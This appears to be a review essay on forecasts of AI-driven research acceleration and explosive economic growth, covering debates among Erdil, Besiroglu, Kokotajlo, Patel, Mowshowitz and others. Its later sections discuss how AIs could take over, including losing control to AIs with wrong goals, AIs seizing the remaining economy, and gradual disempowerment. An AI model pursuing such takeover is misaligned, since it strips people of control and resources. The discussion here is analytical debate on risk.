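This helps Erdil's case more than it might seem to. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but a software-only singularity requires it to keep doing so without extra chips, and Anthropic hasn't tested whether it can.

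Besiroglu also doubted that models could choose good research directions. It is unclear how much an explosion driven by AI research would need that skill, since Patel argued in 2025 that much of AI research consists of small optimisations that many copies of a model could work on at once.

Patel has since become far more confident in that argument. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides METR's findings, he cited Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most went from using about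 $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

His main reason was mathematics, where AI had solved famous problems but could not pose deep questions or found new fields. He thought this weakness would matter less in AI research, because labs care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it. The commentator Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had helped fund, which found that better training data had contributed more to progress than better model designs. Most of the data improvements came from filtering and generating text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

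These arguments make it more plausible that AI will soon automate the work of AI researchers. They provide much less evidence about how far automated researchers could get with a fixed stock of chips, and improving even Patel's measures requires experiments.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

When Patel asked in 2025 how probable a software-only singularity would be if AGI came in 2027, Besiroglu said "Quite high". There would have been little time to add compute, so AGI by then would have required large improvements in software. That would be evidence that researchers can make large gains without many more chips. His answer is consistent with his doubts about a software-only singularity, because he didn't expect AGI in 2027.

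Kokotajlo does expect something close to such an explosion. In his debate with Erdil on 27 November 2026, he said that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would probably accelerate a lot after that. Patel summarised his forecast as superintelligence in 2027. Unless the companies slow down substantially, Kokotajlo expects people to lose control to AIs with the wrong goals within a couple of years, though he doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead by then.

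Erdil named the software-only singularity as his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Patel's written summary says Erdil gave around a 20 percent chance of AIs better than any human expert before 2029, a slightly shorter period. Erdil said he also disagreed on this point with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

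Erdil accepts that better AIs would speed up research, but he doubts that the feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in that. Besiroglu said something similar about the estimates in 2025. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan.

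Erdil and Kokotajlo also differ over data. In Erdil's version of the loop, AIs have a roughly fixed amount of real-world data and a fixed stock of chips, so they would have to get much more out of both. Kokotajlo expects that once research accelerates, AIs will fairly quickly stop needing so much data and will learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. This is at least possible in principle, since people learn from far less data than today's models do, but AIs would still need chips to run experiments to find out how.

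## Why they expected growth of 30 percent a year once AI replaces labour

Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that automating AI research alone would transform the economy, but they thought a huge new supply of workers would. Firms can use their profits to build more factories, but population grows slowly however much an economy invests. Machines are also poor substitutes for people in many jobs, so the supply of labour holds back growth. If an AI could do a person's job, its owner could spend its earnings on chips to run another one. Labour would then accumulate as machines and buildings do, and a richer economy could also afford more research.

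### Scaling everything at once

Erdil told Patel that the output elasticity of labour is about 0.6, meaning that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, and that the figure for capital is about 0.3. With no change in technology, doubling capital alone would raise output by 23 percent, because 2 to the power of 0.3 is 1.23, and doubling both capital and labour would raise it by 87 percent.

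Research makes the effect stronger. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent, an elasticity of 0.32. In their model, growth keeps accelerating if this elasticity and the output elasticities of all the inputs that investment can increase total more than 1. Today capital is the only such input, so the total is 0.62. AI workers would raise it to 1.22, so growth could accelerate even if output depends partly on inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land.

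Patel asked whether China's growth of more than 10 percent a year was the same process, and Erdil said only partly. China accumulated capital, adopted new technology and educated its workers, but its workforce didn't grow much, whereas AI would expand labour and capital together. Mowshowitz objected that China had in effect gained labour too, by moving people out of very unproductive jobs. This makes China weaker evidence that adding labour would triple the growth rate. But Erdil mentioned China mainly to show what fast growth looks like, and it is still useful for that. Over a decade, growth of 10 percent a year multiplies an economy by 2.6, while growth of 30 percent multiplies it by almost 14.

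Besiroglu preferred the Industrial Revolution as a guide to what the extra output would consist of, although Erdil pointed out that it was very slow. People then got antibiotics and new forms of transport, not just more crops and farmhouses, and Besiroglu expected new products to make up most of the extra output this time too. Erdil thought inventing them would not be enough. Edison had to test many filaments to make a practical light bulb, and then build power stations and lines because homes had no electricity.

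### A chip that pays for itself

Besiroglu's simplest argument for fast growth was a calculation about one chip. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 and performed very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain. If the chip ran software as good as the brain's, it could do work worth an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, and its owner could recover the price in four to seven months and buy another. Allowing for some delay, Besiroglu put the doubling time at about a year.

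Growth of 30 percent a year is much slower than that, doubling an economy about every 2.6 years, so the calculation leaves a wide margin for error. If owners reinvested all the earnings, each chip would have to earn only $9,000 a year for the number of chips to grow by 30 percent a year.

The largest assumption is that the software will exist, because nobody knows how to make a chip do everything a brain can. The brain's computing power is also uncertain. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treated as a high estimate, one AI worker would need ten chips costing $300,000 in total and would take three to six years to earn that back. Their 2023 version of the argument was just as sensitive to this estimate. To grow explosively, an economy had to invest about 20 percent of its output, a normal rate, under the lower estimate, but all of its output under the higher one. However,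 they estimated that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which would make the same worker 16 times cheaper after a decade.

With an output elasticity of 0.6 and the same capital, a tenfold increase in labour would also cut wages by 60 percent, to between $20,000 and $40,000, still comfortably above $9,000. A hundredfold increase would cut them to between $8,000 and $16,000, so the capital stock would have to grow as well. Erdil expected human wages to rise at first and eventually fall as AIs competed for the same work.

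The calculation also assumes that chips will still cost $30,000 if demand surges, that there is enough electricity to run them, and that the work needs no robots. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A chip shortage is therefore no longer an early obstacle, but today's agents can't replace whole workers, and having enough chips doesn't mean that software that can is near.

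### Epoch's model

In March 2025, a month before the interview, Epoch AI published a more careful version of the argument in *GATE* (2025), which presents a computer model of a feedback loop. Investment buys computing power to train AI to do more tasks, and then to run digital workers that do them. The economy grows, and part of its output is reinvested in more computing. During the period of automation, the model's economy grew at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year.

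Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in the model could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent required automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then made the model more pessimistic by adding uncertain investors, research benefits that funders couldn't capture, and workers who couldn't change jobs. With 40 percent of tasks automated, growth was still 12 percent a year, about the fastest rate East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century.

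The model's near-term figures are not credible as forecasts. With default settings, it gave 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and put the ideal investment in AI at $25 trillion for 2025 alone. They couldn't fully explain why real investment was so much lower. Epoch's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists several omissions that could help explain the gap, including regulation, competition between AI companies and the cost of collecting data. The model also lets AI do physical jobs without robots, but it leaves out any effect of AI on technology outside computing, which would make growth faster.

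In *On not feeling the AGI*, Mowshowitz complained that Epoch had ignored regulatory, legal and social frictions, and so left out the questions he most wanted answered. That is a fair criticism of GATE as a forecast. GATE is more useful for showing that if AI can do a large minority of all work cheaply, standard economic assumptions allow very fast growth well before full automation.

### Bottlenecks, Baumol and O-rings

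The economist Tyler Cowen had told Patel that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water even though the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. Cowen also raised Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of the economy. As manufacturing gets cheaper, people spend more of their income on care and teaching, so further gains in manufacturing add less to overall growth.

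Erdil and Besiroglu agreed with both points, which confused Mowshowitz because they had spent much of the interview listing bottlenecks and then predicted a boom anyway. The two positions are consistent. A bottleneck limits what one input can do alone, as in their case against a software-only singularity, but it need not stop growth if the economy expands labour, capital and technology together. Their answer fails only if something stays scarce even then, so they asked critics to name it, give its share of the economy and say how badly it would limit everything else.

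Erdil and Besiroglu had calculated the effect of partial automation in their review. They assumed that people still have to do a share f of all tasks, AI does the rest in unlimited quantities, and displaced workers move into the remaining jobs. Output then rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks that people still do | No substitution at all | Elasticity of one third | Elasticity of one half |
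|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |

The first column shows why Erdil stressed that workers can change jobs. Even if the slowest task strictly limits output, moving everyone into the last tenth of tasks gets ten times as much of that work done. But a tenfold rise in output is explosive only if it happens within about nine years, and retraining an accountant as a surgeon or an electrician takes time. The assumption of unlimited AI work is also generous. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that if AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do, output could rise at most tenfold even under full automation.

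Patel also raised as an objection the O-ring theory of production, in which a product depends on many steps and one failure can ruin it. The theory is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Besiroglu found the objection funny because the O-ring model multiplies the inputs together, so output can still grow without limit if one input stays fixed and the others grow. He was right about the formula, but economists who worry about weak links usually assume that inputs are harder to substitute for one another than they are in that model.

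Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed version of their case in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They assume an elasticity below 1 and estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in American business from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. But automation raises growth slowly in their model, because the tasks that people still do limit output. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that were limiting output.

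Jones and Tonetti's paper supports Erdil and Besiroglu more than its title suggests. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth could explode once machines do everything, and disagree mainly about how long that will take. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

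Many lower forecasts don't cover full automation. One forecast collected in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) is that AI will raise productivity by 15 percent over about ten years. It assumes that AI can do tasks only up to the fourth of seven levels of difficulty, and it leaves out physical and outdoor jobs. It could be accurate for AI with those limits even if Erdil and Besiroglu are right about much more capable AI.

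A better reason for doubt is that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, cars and computers, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu answered this kind of argument in 2023 by saying that earlier inventions left labour scarce, while AI could end that scarcity. Current growth figures can't show who is right, because no AI can yet replace labour in general. AI's clearest effect so far is on investment. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the investment boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP by June 2026.

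Erdil also complained that economists confuse growth rates with levels. They ask how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal could get, which would be an objection to ever becoming much richer, even at 2 percent a year. Mowshowitz, who disagreed with much of the interview, thought this was a great point.

### Regulation

Erdil considered regulation the strongest objection. Countries have managed to avoid human cloning, and he said it wouldn't be unreasonable to put a 10 to 20 percent chance on global rules slowing AI enough to prevent explosive growth. He thought countries would find it harder to coordinate on AI, because it is worth far more than cloning and matters to national security. He also thought one large economy going ahead would be enough, and that the United States could grow explosively even if the rest of the world refused to adopt AI. Besiroglu expected many Americans to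 support it because their homes and pension savings would rise in value.

Erdil and Besiroglu's historical precedent for governments failing to control a technology was Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out the machines and blueprints, and Britain had given up by the 1840s. But Britain was trying to keep a technology to itself, while many governments might want to slow AI at home, so the ban's failure is weak evidence of whether they could.

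In the review, Erdil and Besiroglu rated each of nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But the objections together left enough doubt that, even assuming near-complete automation, they thought explosive growth this century was only about as likely as not. Patel's show notes described them as "convinced" it would happen, and Besiroglu did sound more confident in the interview than he had in 2023.

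### Who would hold power

Erdil and Besiroglu expected growth to depend on the whole economy, so they didn't expect AIs to build a separate one. Patel had imagined robot factories multiplying in a desert. Erdil thought this more plausible than a software-only singularity, but less efficient than using existing suppliers and learning from customers everywhere. AIs would gradually do most of the work and receive most of the income.

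Erdil accepted that AIs could then take over if they coordinated, but he doubted they would want to. The United States could invade Guatemala but has little to gain from it. Similarly, AIs that already received almost all income would gain little by seizing the rest, and doing so would damage rules they relied on. He saw no good evidence that more capable AIs would develop hostile goals, and he questioned whether they would act as a single group any more than young people do.

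Patel answered that the East India Company could have kept trading with India's rulers but conquered them instead. He also thought copies of the same model would cooperate more easily with each other than with people. Besiroglu argued that wars often start because each side misjudges the other's strength, so AIs and humans would have good reason to negotiate. Patel said people could also lose control through negotiation, by making small concessions they were too weak to refuse. Besiroglu was much less worried about a peaceful transfer of power, because people could end up far richer.

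Mowshowitz asked why AIs that controlled the economy wouldn't take what was left, or why they would keep providing the public goods people need to survive. This is a serious gap in Erdil's argument. The rules protect people only if AIs can't drop them for humans while keeping them among themselves. European empires often respected property at home while seizing it abroad.

### The cost of waiting

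The founders wanted to automate work as soon as possible because they thought delay would do great harm. Besiroglu estimated that bringing automation forward by a year might be worth tens of trillions of dollars in consumption. Erdil said that each year of delay might cause the deaths of 100 million people alive today, or perhaps 150 or 200 million.

These figures are too high. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so even an AI that immediately prevented every death would save far fewer than 100 million in a year. Deaths will rise as the population ages, which makes 100 million closer to the truth for a delay in the 2040s, but 200 million is more than three times the current total. New medicines would also take time to test and distribute.

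Erdil concluded that opposing faster progress requires giving great weight to the distant future, but his own method doesn't support this. More than 8 billion people are alive, so if a year's delay reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save more than 80 million of them in expectation. That exceeds the 60 million deaths, even without counting anyone not yet born. His case therefore depends on his other claim, that it isn't clear whether delay would reduce the danger at all. He argued that researchers limited to the computing power of 2016 would have learned almost nothing useful about making today's AI safe, and that a pause now would waste time in the same way.

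Mowshowitz collected criticism of Mechanize's announcement from several AI safety researchers. Jan Kulveit said that automating the economy without a plan for gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles, was like building superintelligence without a plan for controlling it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, expected most people to lose from this automation and thought it would contribute directly to runaway AI. Erdil answered the first worry by saying that people would own enough capital to live well after wages fell. Mowshowitz doubted they would keep it, because property rights have never been secure in the long run.

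Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to who was doing it. He said that people in AI safety keep identifying sources of power over AI, such as tests of dangerous abilities, and then others seize them. Besiroglu told him that the founders had never really belonged to that community. Ngo accepted that they were a less central example, but thought they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to stand. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another researcher, welcomed the company as a move towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence. Ngo replied that its product was one of the least specialised he had heard a company pitch, since it aimed to teach AI to coordinate with others and complete long tasks without clear goals.

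Mowshowitz thought the merits of Mechanize depended largely on whether the founders' timeline was right. If superintelligence was decades away, training AI to do ordinary jobs could bring benefits long before it brought serious danger, but if superintelligence was close, that training would leave less time to prepare.
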